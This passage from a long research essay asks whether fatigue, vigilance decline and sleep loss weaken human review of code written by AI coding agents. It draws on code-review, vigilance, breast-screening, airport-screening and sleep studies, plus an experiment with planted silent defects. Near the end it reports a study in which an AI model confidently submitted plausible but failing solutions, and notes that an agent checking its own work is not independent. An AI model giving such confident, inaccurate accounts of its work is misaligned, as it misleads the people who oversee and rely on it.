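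Of the 56 participants who had the corner-case defect in the first file, 34 (61%) found it, compared with 18 of the 50 (36%) who had it in the last file. The researchers express this as 64% lower odds, but the probability of finding the defect fell by about 40%. For the missing "break", 26 of 50 participants (52%) found it in the first file and 24 of 56 (43%) in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

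The first and last files had the same number of defects, and finding one defect did not noticeably affect participants' chances of finding the other. A shortage of defects therefore can't explain the result for the corner case. Participants also kept the first file on screen longer, for an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1 for the last.

Still, the experiment doesn't show that participants were tired. They had only about 250 lines to read, and most probably finished well within an hour. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that people pay less attention to later items in a sequence, or that details from the first files fill their working memory. Participants may also have read the first file carefully to understand the change and then skimmed the rest because they wanted to finish, which even a fully alert reader could do. If so, stopping after an hour wouldn't improve the review of the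 last file, but moving that file to the top would.

Most participants were unaware of the effect. Afterwards, 77 of the 106 said the file's position had not influenced whether they found the corner-case defect. They couldn't know what they would have found with the files in the other order, but their confidence is a reason to be wary when reviewers say a long session hasn't affected them.

The researchers think detection of the corner case suffered more because finding it takes more effort. The reader has to compare the code with its written description, whereas she can recognise a missing "break" as a familiar pattern without understanding the program. This is plausible, but the difference between the two results could be chance, since there was only one defect of each kind and about 50 people saw it in each position.

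### What changes when an agent writes the code

The code in these experiments was short compared with the agent code that people review today. An agent can produce a 2,000-line change in one session. Reading it would take four hours at SmartBear's fastest recommended speed and about 16 hours at Fagan's. Under a time limit, the reviewer would need several sessions to read all the code, unless the agent wrote less.

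The experimental code also had many defects. Dunsmore's students were given code with one for every 20 lines and found something about every ten minutes, which probably helped keep them interested. Agent code that has already passed its tests is likely to contain fewer. If it had one defect per 1,000 lines, someone reading 200 lines an hour would come across one every five hours. Attention might then fade sooner than it did at Strathclyde, as it often does when people watch for rare signals.

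The defects that remain after automatic checks may be harder to find. These checks can often catch a missing "break", but a wrong discount is easy to miss if the tests contain the same mistake. Dunsmore's students also struggled with defects they could recognise only by looking outside the 200 lines in front of them. Half of the students or fewer found each of these defects, with three exceptions, even though they had all written a version of the program themselves. Someone reviewing an agent's work may never have read the surrounding code.

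Agents usually attach a description to their changes, as some of Cisco's authors did. SmartBear credits those notes with making people reread their own work. An agent can check its work too, but a clear description doesn't show that it has. If Conley is right about how notes affect reviewers, such descriptions could make reviewers less critical without removing any defects before the review.

Agent sessions are better suited to studying fatigue in one respect, because an agent keeps producing new code, whereas Dunsmore's students had the same ten defects in front of them throughout. If reviewers found fewer defects in the third hour than in the first, and the code was equally faulty in both, running out of defects to find would not explain the drop. An experimenter would also have to allow for interruptions. Someone directing an agent keeps switching between prompting, waiting and reading,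 which may make it harder to keep the program in mind than it was for the students, who could read without interruption.

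## Watching for rare faults in the laboratory, in breast screening and at airports

The idea that concentration fails after a fixed time owes much to vigilance research, which began with radar. During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for the small blips that meant German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter about tank crews, reports that the airmen missed more blips as a patrol went on, even though they were well trained and had good reason to be careful. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

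Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, was a simple, monotonous version of the job. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white surface, one step every second, and observers had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 in 30 minutes. At those rates, one movement in every 100 to 150 was a signal. Some sessions lasted two hours.

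Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more gradually for the rest of the session. Later studies found that at least half of the loss came within the first 15 minutes and that performance usually levelled off after 20 to 35 minutes. These results give little support to a one-hour rule for code review. If reviewers behaved like Mackworth's observers, most of their decline would occur well before the hour was up.

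Shalev reports that a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored performance completely. A telephone message urging the observer to try harder also restored it for a time, although people who were waiting for the call did worse overall. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, that telling observers how well they were doing also reduced or removed the decline.

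The size of the effect depends on the display. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. When the signal didn't require the eyes to move or readjust, the loss was small and almost all of it occurred within about 35 minutes. Moving displays produced larger losses, which he attributed partly to tired eyes. He also sharply criticised most experimenters for giving participants too little practice, and found that few had established how well participants could detect the signal before the watch began.

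### Attention that runs out and attention that drifts

Psychologists have two main explanations for the decrement. One is that watching takes effort and draws on a limited supply of attention, which runs down faster than it recovers. The other is that the task is too dull to hold the watcher's attention, so the mind wanders. Both explain why a break helps, since it offers rest and relief from the monotony.

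The two explanations make different predictions for harder tasks. If attention runs out, a harder task should use it up sooner. Consistent with this, people who monitored three displays at once in a 1963 experiment began to perform worse from the first signals. If attention drifts, however, a more complex task should help by keeping the mind occupied. This fits other experiments from the same period, in which observers watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and showed little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout.

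*Vigilance and Target Detection* calls the contradiction unresolved but describes an experiment that may help explain it. People practised a detection task over hundreds of trials until it became automatic, and their performance then stayed stable. Performance declined only in tasks that still required deliberate effort. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will explain all the results, and think several causes often operate at once.

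Someone directing a coding agent could experience both. Her attention may drift while she watches the agent run commands that are nearly always harmless, and it may run out when she then has to read 2,000 lines of its code. More variety might help with the drifting, but it seems unlikely to help with the exhaustion.

### Lower sensitivity or a higher threshold

An observer who reports fewer signals may have lost sensitivity or raised her response threshold. Researchers have disagreed about this since 1963, when two papers applied signal detection theory to the decrement, one reporting a higher threshold and the other lower sensitivity.

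By the late 1970s the evidence favoured the explanation that observers report fewer signals over time because their threshold for reporting one rises. A review by John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, found that observers consistently became stricter with time, while their sensitivity often did not change. Raja Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came in quick succession and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

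See and colleagues challenged that view in a 1995 review of 42 studies, which Klein and Feltmate describe in detail. Sensitivity declined in the large majority of the 138 experimental conditions, and the median drop was about half a standard deviation. Sensitivity also fell outside the conditions that Parasuraman had identified.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many such losses could be an illusion. Most observers make hardly any false alarms, so a higher threshold can't measurably reduce them. Suppose an observer's threshold rises by half a standard deviation. Her false alarm rate falls from 1 in 1,000 harmless events to 1 in 6,000, and her hit rate falls from 80% to 63%. In a half-hour with 200 harmless events, she will probably make no false alarms at either threshold. The experimenter finds fewer hits and no change in false alarms, and calculates that d′ has dropped by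 about 0.5, although it hasn't changed.

To test the idea, the researchers asked people to watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. Some participants also saw occasional lures, names of animals without four legs, which were tempting enough to produce false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers counted every response, but it held steady when they compared only targets and lures. The threshold for responding rose in both analyses.

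Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier research. Klein and Feltmate agree, and although they accept that some measured losses are artefacts, they think it unwarranted to rule out lower sensitivity in every task. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, give more weight to Thomson and colleagues' side. One recent experiment found lower sensitivity, a higher threshold and more lapses, in which the observer doesn't respond at all. In later studies that used the same method, only the changes in threshold and lapses were robust.

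Lapses of attention look like a loss of sensitivity in the counts, just as unread changes do in code review. An experimenter could look for lapses by planting some defects that no attentive reader would overlook.

A rising threshold may also have little to do with tiredness. Practice sessions usually contain far more signals than the real one, so observers expect too many and report too readily at first, then become stricter as they learn how rare the signals are. A 1978 reanalysis of 30 studies found strong support for this explanation. A developer who has just switched to a new agent might make the same adjustment in her first week, even if she is well rested.

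### Breast screening

In 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detection does not decline when a signal stays in view. A tumour on a mammogram and a defect in code both stay visible for as long as the reader looks, unlike the skip of the clock hand in Mackworth's experiment, which was over in a second. Mammogram readers are also professionals whose mistakes have consequences.

In England, two specialists examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They work through batches with a median size of 35 women, normally in the same order. If both readers get worse towards the end, the same women receive two poor readings. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested having the second reader work in reverse order in a randomly chosen half of the batches, so that each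 reader was fresh for the cases the other reached last.

The trial covered 1.2 million women over a year. According to Healio (2016), it involved 360 readers, about half of them radiologists, in 46 centres. Reversing the order made no detectable difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders differed and in 0.87% when they were the same. They recalled 4.14% of women when the orders differed and 4.17% when they were the same, according to HealthManagement (2016).

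That result provides little evidence about long sessions, because the remedy could help only if readers' performance declined within a single batch, which takes roughly 20 to 40 minutes. But many readers go through several batches in a row, and the software had recorded the time of every decision. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used those times to reconstruct each reader's sessions, counting any gap of 20 minutes or more as a break. They followed readers through up to 200 women's cases, which took most readers more than two hours.

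| Position since the last break | Women recalled | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th woman | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th woman | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Readers became faster and recalled fewer women, but the proportion of cancers they found did not fall significantly. The women they stopped recalling were therefore mostly healthy, so overall accuracy improved. The researchers attribute the change to a higher threshold for recall and a shorter search, and recommend letting readers decide when to stop.

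The data on cancers are consistent with no decline in detection, but they don't rule out one large enough to matter for a screening programme. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional women, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8%, with an interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%.

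In Norwegian records covering 610,104 women and 148 radiologists, correct recalls fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases. The English estimate implies a fall in correct recalls of about 4% over the same number of cases, so the two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues offer another explanation, that both groups raised their thresholds for recall but started from different levels. A reader who recalls women on the faintest suspicion can become stricter and lose almost nothing except false alarms, while one who is already strict will start to miss cancers. By the same logic, a code reviewer who queries every doubtful line can query slightly fewer without missing many faults, but one who objects only to blatant errors cannot.

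The order of the cases doesn't explain the English pattern, because readers who went through the batches in reverse also sped up and recalled fewer women. Differences between readers who prefer long sessions and those who prefer short ones don't explain it either, since recall and reading time fell in sessions of every length. But readers could stop when they liked. Those who felt tired after 80 women may have gone home, so that the readers who reached the 180th woman were usually ones who still felt fine. A developer who can't make herself stop working at two in the morning doesn't have the safeguard of quitting when tired.

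Readers recalled more women after a break, with no clear gain in the cancers they found. They began by recalling about 5% of women after at least eight hours away and about 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more, and in both cases the rate then fell again. Similarly, a code reviewer who rejects more changes after lunch may simply have lowered her threshold for rejecting them.

### The 20-minute limit at airports

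European Union rules limit airport security officers to about 20 minutes of continuous work on X-ray images of passengers' bags. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) point out that this limit is a precaution without clear evidence behind it. They gave officers an hour of simulated screening. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Both groups maintained their performance for the hour, and the breaks made no difference. The officers' threshold for flagging a bag shifted early in the task and also depended on how often the bags contained a prohibited item.

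*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-month study at an airport, run there because a simulation can't reproduce the pressure of a real checkpoint. Some officers kept to the usual 20 minutes, while others could continue for up to an hour and take a break when they wanted one. Airports routinely insert images of fictional threats among the real bags, so the researchers had a known set of targets. The two groups caught about the same percentage of these, according to the summary by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, and officers felt more engaged when they could choose when to stop.

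However, officers' detection did get worse with time when bags came quickly, though it showed little sign of decline when the number of bags was low or moderate. The study involved only 22 officers, so the point at which the decline begins is uncertain. Still, it suggests that a time limit could be useful at busy times even if it is unnecessary at quiet ones.

A detection rate can be steady but poor, so an inspection can fail even when nobody is tired. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention an undercover test in which airport staff missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives.

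### How code review compares

Code review shares some features with each of these tasks. The table compares them on the four that seem to matter most for vigilance.

| | Clock test | Breast screening | Airport X-ray | Review of agent code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How rare the fault is | 1 in 100–150 movements | About 9 in 1,000 women | Real threats very rare, test images more common | Varies by agent, usually unknown |
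| Who sets the pace | The apparatus | The reader, within a workload | The officer and the queue | The reviewer, with agents adding to the queue |
| Reasoning per item | Almost none | Expert search, often under a minute | Brief search | Minutes or hours of tracing logic |
| Feedback on misses | None unless the experimenter gives it | Up to years later | Possible at once for test images | Late or never for silent defects |

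The effect of rarity probably carries over to code review. In a 1969 experiment where signals made up between 2% and 36% of events, observers reported a smaller share of the signals, and made fewer false alarms, when signals were rarer. Airport officers also adjusted their threshold to the number of prohibited items. Reviewers will therefore probably object less readily as coding agents improve and faults become rarer. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment fits this pattern.

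Defects may be as rare per line of code as cancers are in breast screening. But a pull request contains hundreds of lines, and SmartBear's reviewers at Cisco found something to correct in about four reviews out of ten. Such a reviewer gets regular reminders that defects exist. Someone answering approval prompts may go for weeks without seeing a dangerous command, and so is closer to the position of Mackworth's observers.

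Mackworth's half-hour figure does not apply to code review, because his observers had one second to notice each skip and could not go back, whereas a code reviewer can reread a function as often as she likes. An approval prompt also stays open until she answers it. The breast-screening results suggest that people who control their own pace can work for about two hours without a large loss in performance, but they don't show what happens after six hours or at night. A reviewer has only partial control over her pace when four agents are producing code at once. In that case, the decline among busy airport officers is probably the better guide, though it was measured in only 22 people.

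The good results from breast screening are harder to apply to code review because the two tasks can involve different kinds of reasoning. Experts can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that a mammogram contains something abnormal, and that impression guides the rest of their search. A practised programmer may spot a missing "break" in a similar way, but finding a defect like the wrong membership discount takes the kind of deliberate effort that was vulnerable to decline in the practice experiment. However, the mind has less reason to wander when a problem is interesting. None of these studies measured how well people follow a chain of logic through several files, so the effect of time on that ability remains an open question.

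Feedback eliminated or reduced the decrement in Mackworth's laboratory, but code reviewers get it unevenly. If a reviewer objects to sound code, a colleague may correct her within the hour, but if she approves a silent defect, she may not find out until months later, when she has forgotten the review, or she may never find out. Mammogram readers have a similar problem. Tests soon show whether a recalled woman has cancer, but a missed cancer may take up to three years to appear in the records. Learning mainly from false alarms gives people a reason to raise their threshold for reporting a fault, whether or not they are tired.

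## Programming after lost sleep

Vigilance studies mostly track how attention changes within a session. A developer who directs agents until three in the morning may have a different problem the next day, because sleep loss should impair her from the first change she opens. In *Need for Sleep*, Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues (2018) asked students to write a program after a night without sleep, in what they describe as the first direct study of sleep loss in software development.

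### One night awake

The participants were 45 final-year computer science students at the University of Basilicata in Italy. Twenty-three agreed to stay awake the night before, and the other 22 slept for six and a half hours on average. At nine in the morning, both groups started the same 90-minute exercise, writing a Java program that translates English into Pig Latin ("hello" becomes "ellohay"). The exercise called for test-first development, in which the programmer writes a small failing test and then the code to make it pass.

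The researchers measured correctness with 13 checks that the students had not seen. Rested students passed 28.6% of them on average (about 3.7 checks) and sleep-deprived students 14.4% (about 1.9). No student passed more than seven. The researchers measured engagement with a plug-in that sorted each student's actions in the code editor into episodes of work, such as writing a test and then making it pass. They counted the episodes and calculated the share that followed the test-first method.

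The law and university rules barred the researchers from making anyone give up sleep, so the students chose their own groups. Those who stayed awake were about two years older on average, and only two were women, compared with six in the other group. Average grades were almost the same. An earlier homework assignment is a better comparison of the groups before the sleepless night.

| Group average | Homework, rested group | Homework, sleep-deprived group | Experiment, rested group | Experiment, sleep-deprived group |
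|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks passed | 76.8% | 70.4% | 28.6% | 14.4% |
| Episodes of work | 6.8 | 10.5 | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| Share of work that was test-first | 22.9% | 10.1% | 45.4% | 25.3% |

The students who later stayed awake had scored only slightly lower on the homework, so a difference in ability probably explains little of the gap in correctness. The test-first result is much weaker evidence of an effect of sleep loss, because these students had followed the method less than half as often as the other students even before they lost any sleep. The engagement result does suggest an effect, because the group that stayed awake had been more active on the homework but was less active in the experiment. However, only the difference in correctness was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing three measures.

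The fall of about 50% is in the share of checks passed. Fucci and colleagues also write that the sleep-deprived students' code was about 50% more likely to fall short of the requirements, but this doesn't follow, because the share of failed checks rose from 71% to 86%, an increase of about a fifth.

It is also unclear whether the sleep-deprived students wrote worse code or just less of it. Both groups passed roughly one check for every two episodes of work, so the sleep-deprived students may mainly have been slower. The students also knew the study was about sleep deprivation, so some who had stayed awake may have expected to do badly and tried less hard.

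### From writing code to reviewing it

The participants were students who averaged about half a year of professional experience, and more experienced developers might cope better or worse. The sleep-deprived students had been awake for a median of only 18 hours, so about half of them had last got up at three in the afternoon or later. A developer who gets up at eight and is still approving changes at two in the morning has been awake just as long.

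The larger difference is that the students were writing code rather than reviewing it. A programmer who makes a mistake often gets an error message. The sleep-deprived students needed such help more: in an analysis that the researchers added after seeing the data, a larger share of their actions went into fixing syntax errors. A reviewer who overlooks a silent defect gets no such message. Fatigue can also leave a programmer with an unfinished program, whereas a tired reviewer can approve a change as quickly as ever. If a coding agent had written the Pig Latin program, there would have been no drop in the students' output to show that anything was wrong.

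If sleep loss mainly makes people slower, a reviewer without a deadline could compensate by taking longer. Extra time would help less if sleep loss also affected her understanding, and the students' comments suggest that it might. One reported being unable to read and understand properly. Another, whose attention had deteriorated more than anyone else's in a reaction test, wrote, "I easily had doubts about pieces of code which I would otherwise grasp". A reviewer who doubts sound code might raise more false alarms, or might stop trusting her doubts and approve everything. The experiment didn't measure hits or false alarms, so it doesn't show how sleep loss affects a reviewer's sensitivity or response threshold.

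None of the sleep experiments discussed here tested code review, so any effect of sleep loss on review has to be inferred from its effects on writing code and on simpler tasks.

### Two weeks of short nights

Most developers who work late with agents get some sleep, but too little. For example, a developer might prompt an agent until 2 a.m. and have a meeting at 9 a.m. In a review of the idea of "sleep debt", Van Dongen et al. (2003) trace the phrase to Kleitman, who used it about forty years earlier for people with this pattern of going to bed later but still getting up at the same time.

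Van Dongen's group also published an experiment on such a pattern the same year. It included 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38. The researchers randomly assigned people to four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks, and in a separate part of the study kept people awake for three nights. All participants lived in a laboratory under continuous observation. One test measured lapses in attention, in which a person takes at least half a second to react to a signal. Others measured working memory and mental arithmetic.

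Performance got steadily worse over the two weeks with six hours in bed a night, and worse still with four. The study's main result is that six hours or less can do as much harm as two nights without sleep, but soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* points out that this combines two groups. After 14 nights, the six-hour group did about as badly on lapses and the working-memory test as people who had missed one night of sleep. Only the four-hour group reached the two-night level, and in mental arithmetic even that group reached only the one-night level. Short nights may therefore affect tasks that require reasoning less than simple attention, and code review depends on both.

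The researchers found that lapses increased almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.84 hours at a stretch. Someone who spends six hours in bed each night is up for 18 hours a day, 2.16 hours past that point, which adds up to about 30 hours over 14 days. The table gives the same calculation for other schedules, assuming that someone who misses a night's sleep stays up until midnight the next day.

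| Schedule | Total hours awake beyond the limit |
|---|---|
| 8 hours in bed for 14 nights | 2 |
| 6 hours in bed for 14 nights | 30 |
| 4 hours in bed for 14 nights | 58 |
| One missed night (40 hours awake) | 24 |
| Two missed nights (64 hours awake) | 48 |

The totals roughly match the comparison with missed nights, but they aren't independent evidence for it, because the researchers derived the limit from the same data. A separate experiment, *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), also found that the harm accumulates. Lapses rose steadily over a week among volunteers who spent three hours a night in bed.

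A single short night does much less damage. *Dose-response relationship between sleep duration and human psychomotor vigilance and subjective alertness* compared people who had slept for zero, two, five or eight hours and took the tests at ten the next morning. Their attention improved quickly with the first hours of sleep and then levelled off. On the fitted curve, the share of the possible benefit that a person gets from t hours of sleep is approximately

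1 − e^(−t/2.14)

This gives 61% for two hours, 90% for five and 98% for eight. A developer who sleeps for five hours one night may notice little difference at work the next morning and conclude that five hours is enough. Fucci and colleagues cite a study that measured the reaction speed of more than 31,000 people from their typing and clicking on Microsoft's search engine. One night of less than six hours' sleep slowed them by up to 4%, but full recovery from two such nights in a row could take six days.

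The people in the two-week experiment didn't seem to notice how much their performance had declined. Their sleepiness ratings rose at first and then only slightly, while their test results kept getting worse. The ratings also did not clearly distinguish the four-hour group from the six-hour group. A reviewer in her second week of short nights may therefore feel about as tired as she did in the first few days and believe she has adapted. Some of the developers who describe sleepless months with agents did notice that something was wrong, but others who sleep almost as little may not.

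### Differences between people

Sleep loss affects some people much more than others, and the same people tend to be affected most each time. In an experiment that Van Dongen and three colleagues published in 2004, 21 healthy adults stayed awake for 36 hours on three occasions, at least two weeks apart. They spent 12 hours a night in bed for the week before two of these occasions, and six hours a night for the week before the other. The differences between people were large compared with the effect of the week of short nights, and they were consistent across the three occasions. How well people performed when rested did not explain these differences.

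The differences fell into three separate groups: how people felt, how well they processed information, and how well they sustained attention. Someone can therefore feel fine but have trouble paying attention, or stay alert but think poorly. Many developers who regularly work through the night may cope unusually well, since those who cope badly have more reason to stop. But a developer who feels fine can't safely assume she is one of them.

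Fucci and colleagues checked that students in the sleep-deprived group had stayed awake by asking them and by giving them a ten-minute reaction test, once a few days earlier and again on the morning of the experiment. If any of a student's five scores on the test had improved, the researchers assumed the student had slept. Eight of the 23 students failed this check, and the main results exclude them. Some of the eight may have stayed awake but coped well. If so, excluding them removed the most resilient students and could have exaggerated the effect of sleep loss.

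Excluding the eight students made little difference, because the average for all 23 was 15.1%. That implies that the eight passed about 16% of the checks, far below the rested group's 28.6%. If they had stayed awake, the reaction test did not predict their poor programming, which fits the finding that attention and thinking can suffer separately. If they had slept, something other than lost sleep must explain their low scores, and it may have affected the other 15 as well. Eight people are too few to tell which is true, but the second possibility is a reason not to be too quick to attribute the whole 50% fall to lost sleep.

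### Bugs committed after midnight

Records of ordinary software work cover far more people, although they don't show how anyone slept. Eyolfson, Tan and Lam (2011), in *Do Time of Day and Developer Experience Affect Commit Bugginess?*, examined the Linux kernel and the database system PostgreSQL. They searched for commits with "fix" in their description, traced the corrected lines back to the commits that had last changed them, and counted those earlier commits as buggy. Their longer article, *Correlations between Bugginess and Time-Based Commit Characteristics*, adds the Xorg server, which handles graphical display. The table shows the share of buggy commits by local time.

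| Project | Midnight to 4 a.m. | 8 a.m. to noon | All hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 29.4% | 22.6% | 25.6% |
| PostgreSQL | 26.5% | 19.8% | 24.3% |
| Xorg server | 24.1% | 18.0% | 20.3% |

In all three projects, night commits were buggier than average and morning commits were less buggy. The night-time increase was two to four percentage points, smaller than the effect of experience in the Linux kernel. There, about 30% of commits by developers with less than two years on the project were buggy, compared with about 21% for other developers. Less experienced developers also committed more between midnight and 2 a.m., but the night-time increase appeared in both groups, so inexperience doesn't fully explain it.

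The method misses bugs that nobody has fixed and counts some sound code as buggy, for instance when a later "fix" only adapts it to new requirements. In samples of 200 commits from each project, 75% to 87% of the commits that the method identified as fixes were fixes. These errors could explain the difference between night and day only if they were more common at some hours than at others.

PostgreSQL is the most relevant of the three projects to code review. Most of its changes come from people who can't add them to the main code themselves. One of a small group of committers does the final check and adds the change, and the records give the time it was added. Code added at two in the morning has therefore often just had its final review, so these records are the closest thing here to field evidence on reviewing at night. Eyolfson and colleagues suggest that tired committers may miss corner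 cases, but they say their data don't establish a cause. The night-time increase in buggy commits was smallest in PostgreSQL, and its commits were also buggier than average between 6 and 10 p.m., when most people are not yet short of sleep.

A study of a commercial project, *Why software repositories are not used for defect-insertion circumstance analysis more often* (Prechelt and Pepper, 2014), also points to the evening. It analysed the company's own records, and the worst hour for bugs was 8 p.m., according to *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (Claes, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2018). Claes and colleagues suggest that both patterns may arise because developers reach the end of a stretch of work, want to be done and commit too early. That would be a matter of impatience or time on task, and a good night's sleep beforehand might not prevent it.

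Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Work Rhythms in Software Development and Their Effects on Technical Performance*, associate moderate overtime with good performance in projects from 110 organisations. They measured performance by popularity and the number of lines changed, so their result doesn't contradict the finding about bugs.

### Who commits at night

Night commits may also be buggier because different people make them. Claes and colleagues found that, among the most active Firefox developers, half of those who worked mainly outside office hours were unpaid, compared with a tenth of those who kept to office hours. Unpaid developers may have less time to test, or may already have done a day's work elsewhere. The size of the changes is a less likely explanation, since it hardly differed between office hours and the rest of the day across the 87 projects that Claes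 and colleagues examined.

Someone who commits at 1 a.m. isn't necessarily short of sleep. *Morning or Evening?* (2021) notes that developers who commit late may be evening types, and an evening type who sleeps until ten can be well rested. The time of a commit also shows only when the work ended. A developer who commits code after midnight may have struggled with it all afternoon, and difficult code is likely to have more bugs whenever she finishes it.

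Some developers also avoid committing late because it has caused problems before. A PostgreSQL committer whose post appears in Postgres Weekly stopped after several of his changes caused failures on the project's test machines. If cautious developers do this more than others, the remaining night commits will come disproportionately from less cautious ones. His working hours also changed with his job and when he moved from the United States to Europe, so developers' commit times can change without a change in how much they sleep.

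Comparing each developer's night commits with their own daytime commits, which Eyolfson and colleagues proposed as future work, would remove many of these differences. An early study of AI-written code, *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), shows how much this can matter. It analysed how often American programmers accepted suggestions from GitHub Copilot, which at the time completed code as they typed. They accepted 23% of suggestions outside typical working hours and 21.2% during them, but people who normally programmed only during working hours accepted fewer when they worked outside them. The higher overall rate therefore seems to come at least partly from who was programming at those times and what they were working on, which makes it weak evidence of less careful checking in the evening.

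## An experiment with thirty-six programmers and hidden defects

Commit records show when developers finished their code, but not how many defects a reviewer could have caught. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in code from a coding agent, so they knew exactly what there was to find. They also recorded how confident the programmers felt, where they looked and how their bodies responded. The sessions were short and the researchers did not vary anyone's sleep, so the experiment can't measure fatigue directly, but it does show how people miss defects when they have little reason to be tired.

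### Six tasks and an unreliable agent

The 36 participants were between 19 and 35 years old and knew at least basic Python. Each produced six small functions for software a gym might use. The agent wrote its code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent, and run automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. They moved on once the checks passed and they were satisfied. The researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

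Participants did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, contained a silent defect on another, and failed visibly on the third, with failed checks and a comment pointing out the problem. The order varied between participants but was the same in both rounds for each person. After the first round, participants saw the results for their three solutions.

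In the billing task, the function had to add up what each gym member owed, including refunds and cancelled charges. If a member paid $40 and then got the $40 back, her total should have been zero. The agent's code treated the refund like a cancellation and skipped it, so her total stayed at $40. The code still passed the automatic checks. It would also have given the right answer in a test with a cancelled charge, because cancelled charges should be skipped. A participant could expose the defect only by testing a charge together with a refund or by noticing the mistake while reading the code.

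Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result, or 39%. The rate varied by defect, as the table shows.

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest one | 5 of 11 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed status instead of the latest one | 4 of 12 |
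| Attendance | Drops members who attend a second class | 3 of 12 |
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 |

The 39% can't serve as an estimate for everyday review. Two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty, probably far more than most developers see, and people are less likely to object when faults are rare. On the other hand, one participant said they would have checked more if the tasks had seemed important.

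### Checks that could not reveal the defect

Most participants who missed a defect had checked the code in some way. Dissanayake and colleagues used the logs to work out how far each person had got.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example supplied | 23 |
| Tested a particular requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
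| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. The difficult step was thinking of what might be wrong. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test capital letters, tried some, and saw the code fail.

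A tired developer might well invent fewer awkward cases but keep rerunning examples, because inventing a case takes deliberate effort and rerunning an example takes almost no thought. A count of her checks would then show no decline. The experiment doesn't test this idea, but it does show that the number of checks is a poor measure of review.

Some participants asked the agent to check its own work or write the tests. This can help if the person understands what the tests cover, but the agent may repeat its original misunderstanding. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four AI models from 2025 repeatedly on 50 programming tasks. GPT-5 submitted a solution every time, but only 44% passed the tests. Most of its failures were on tasks where it submitted a plausible solution in all five runs and none passed. Newer agents make fewer such mistakes, but an agent's review of its own work is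 still not independent.

Programmers who rated themselves as more skilled resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of using agents had no detectable effect.

### Confidence and the sense of having been thorough

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they chose 4 or 5. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 when participants had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. In the conflicts task, where 11 of the 12 participants handed in faulty code, confidence averaged 4.08.

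The timing of the question partly explains this. Participants moved on only when they were satisfied, so almost all of them had a reason to feel confident. Those who had found and fixed a defect knew they had improved their code, and those who had missed it had usually seen only passing checks.

Confidence is therefore a poor guide to when to stop reviewing. A developer who plans to stop once she feels unsure may carry on for hours, because she feels about as sure after missing a defect as after fixing one. People who are short of sleep can also misjudge how much their performance has declined.

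*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a simpler task. The researchers asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a function has returned the right kind of result. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but recognised only 49% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6, not far above guessing. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether they were right or wrong.

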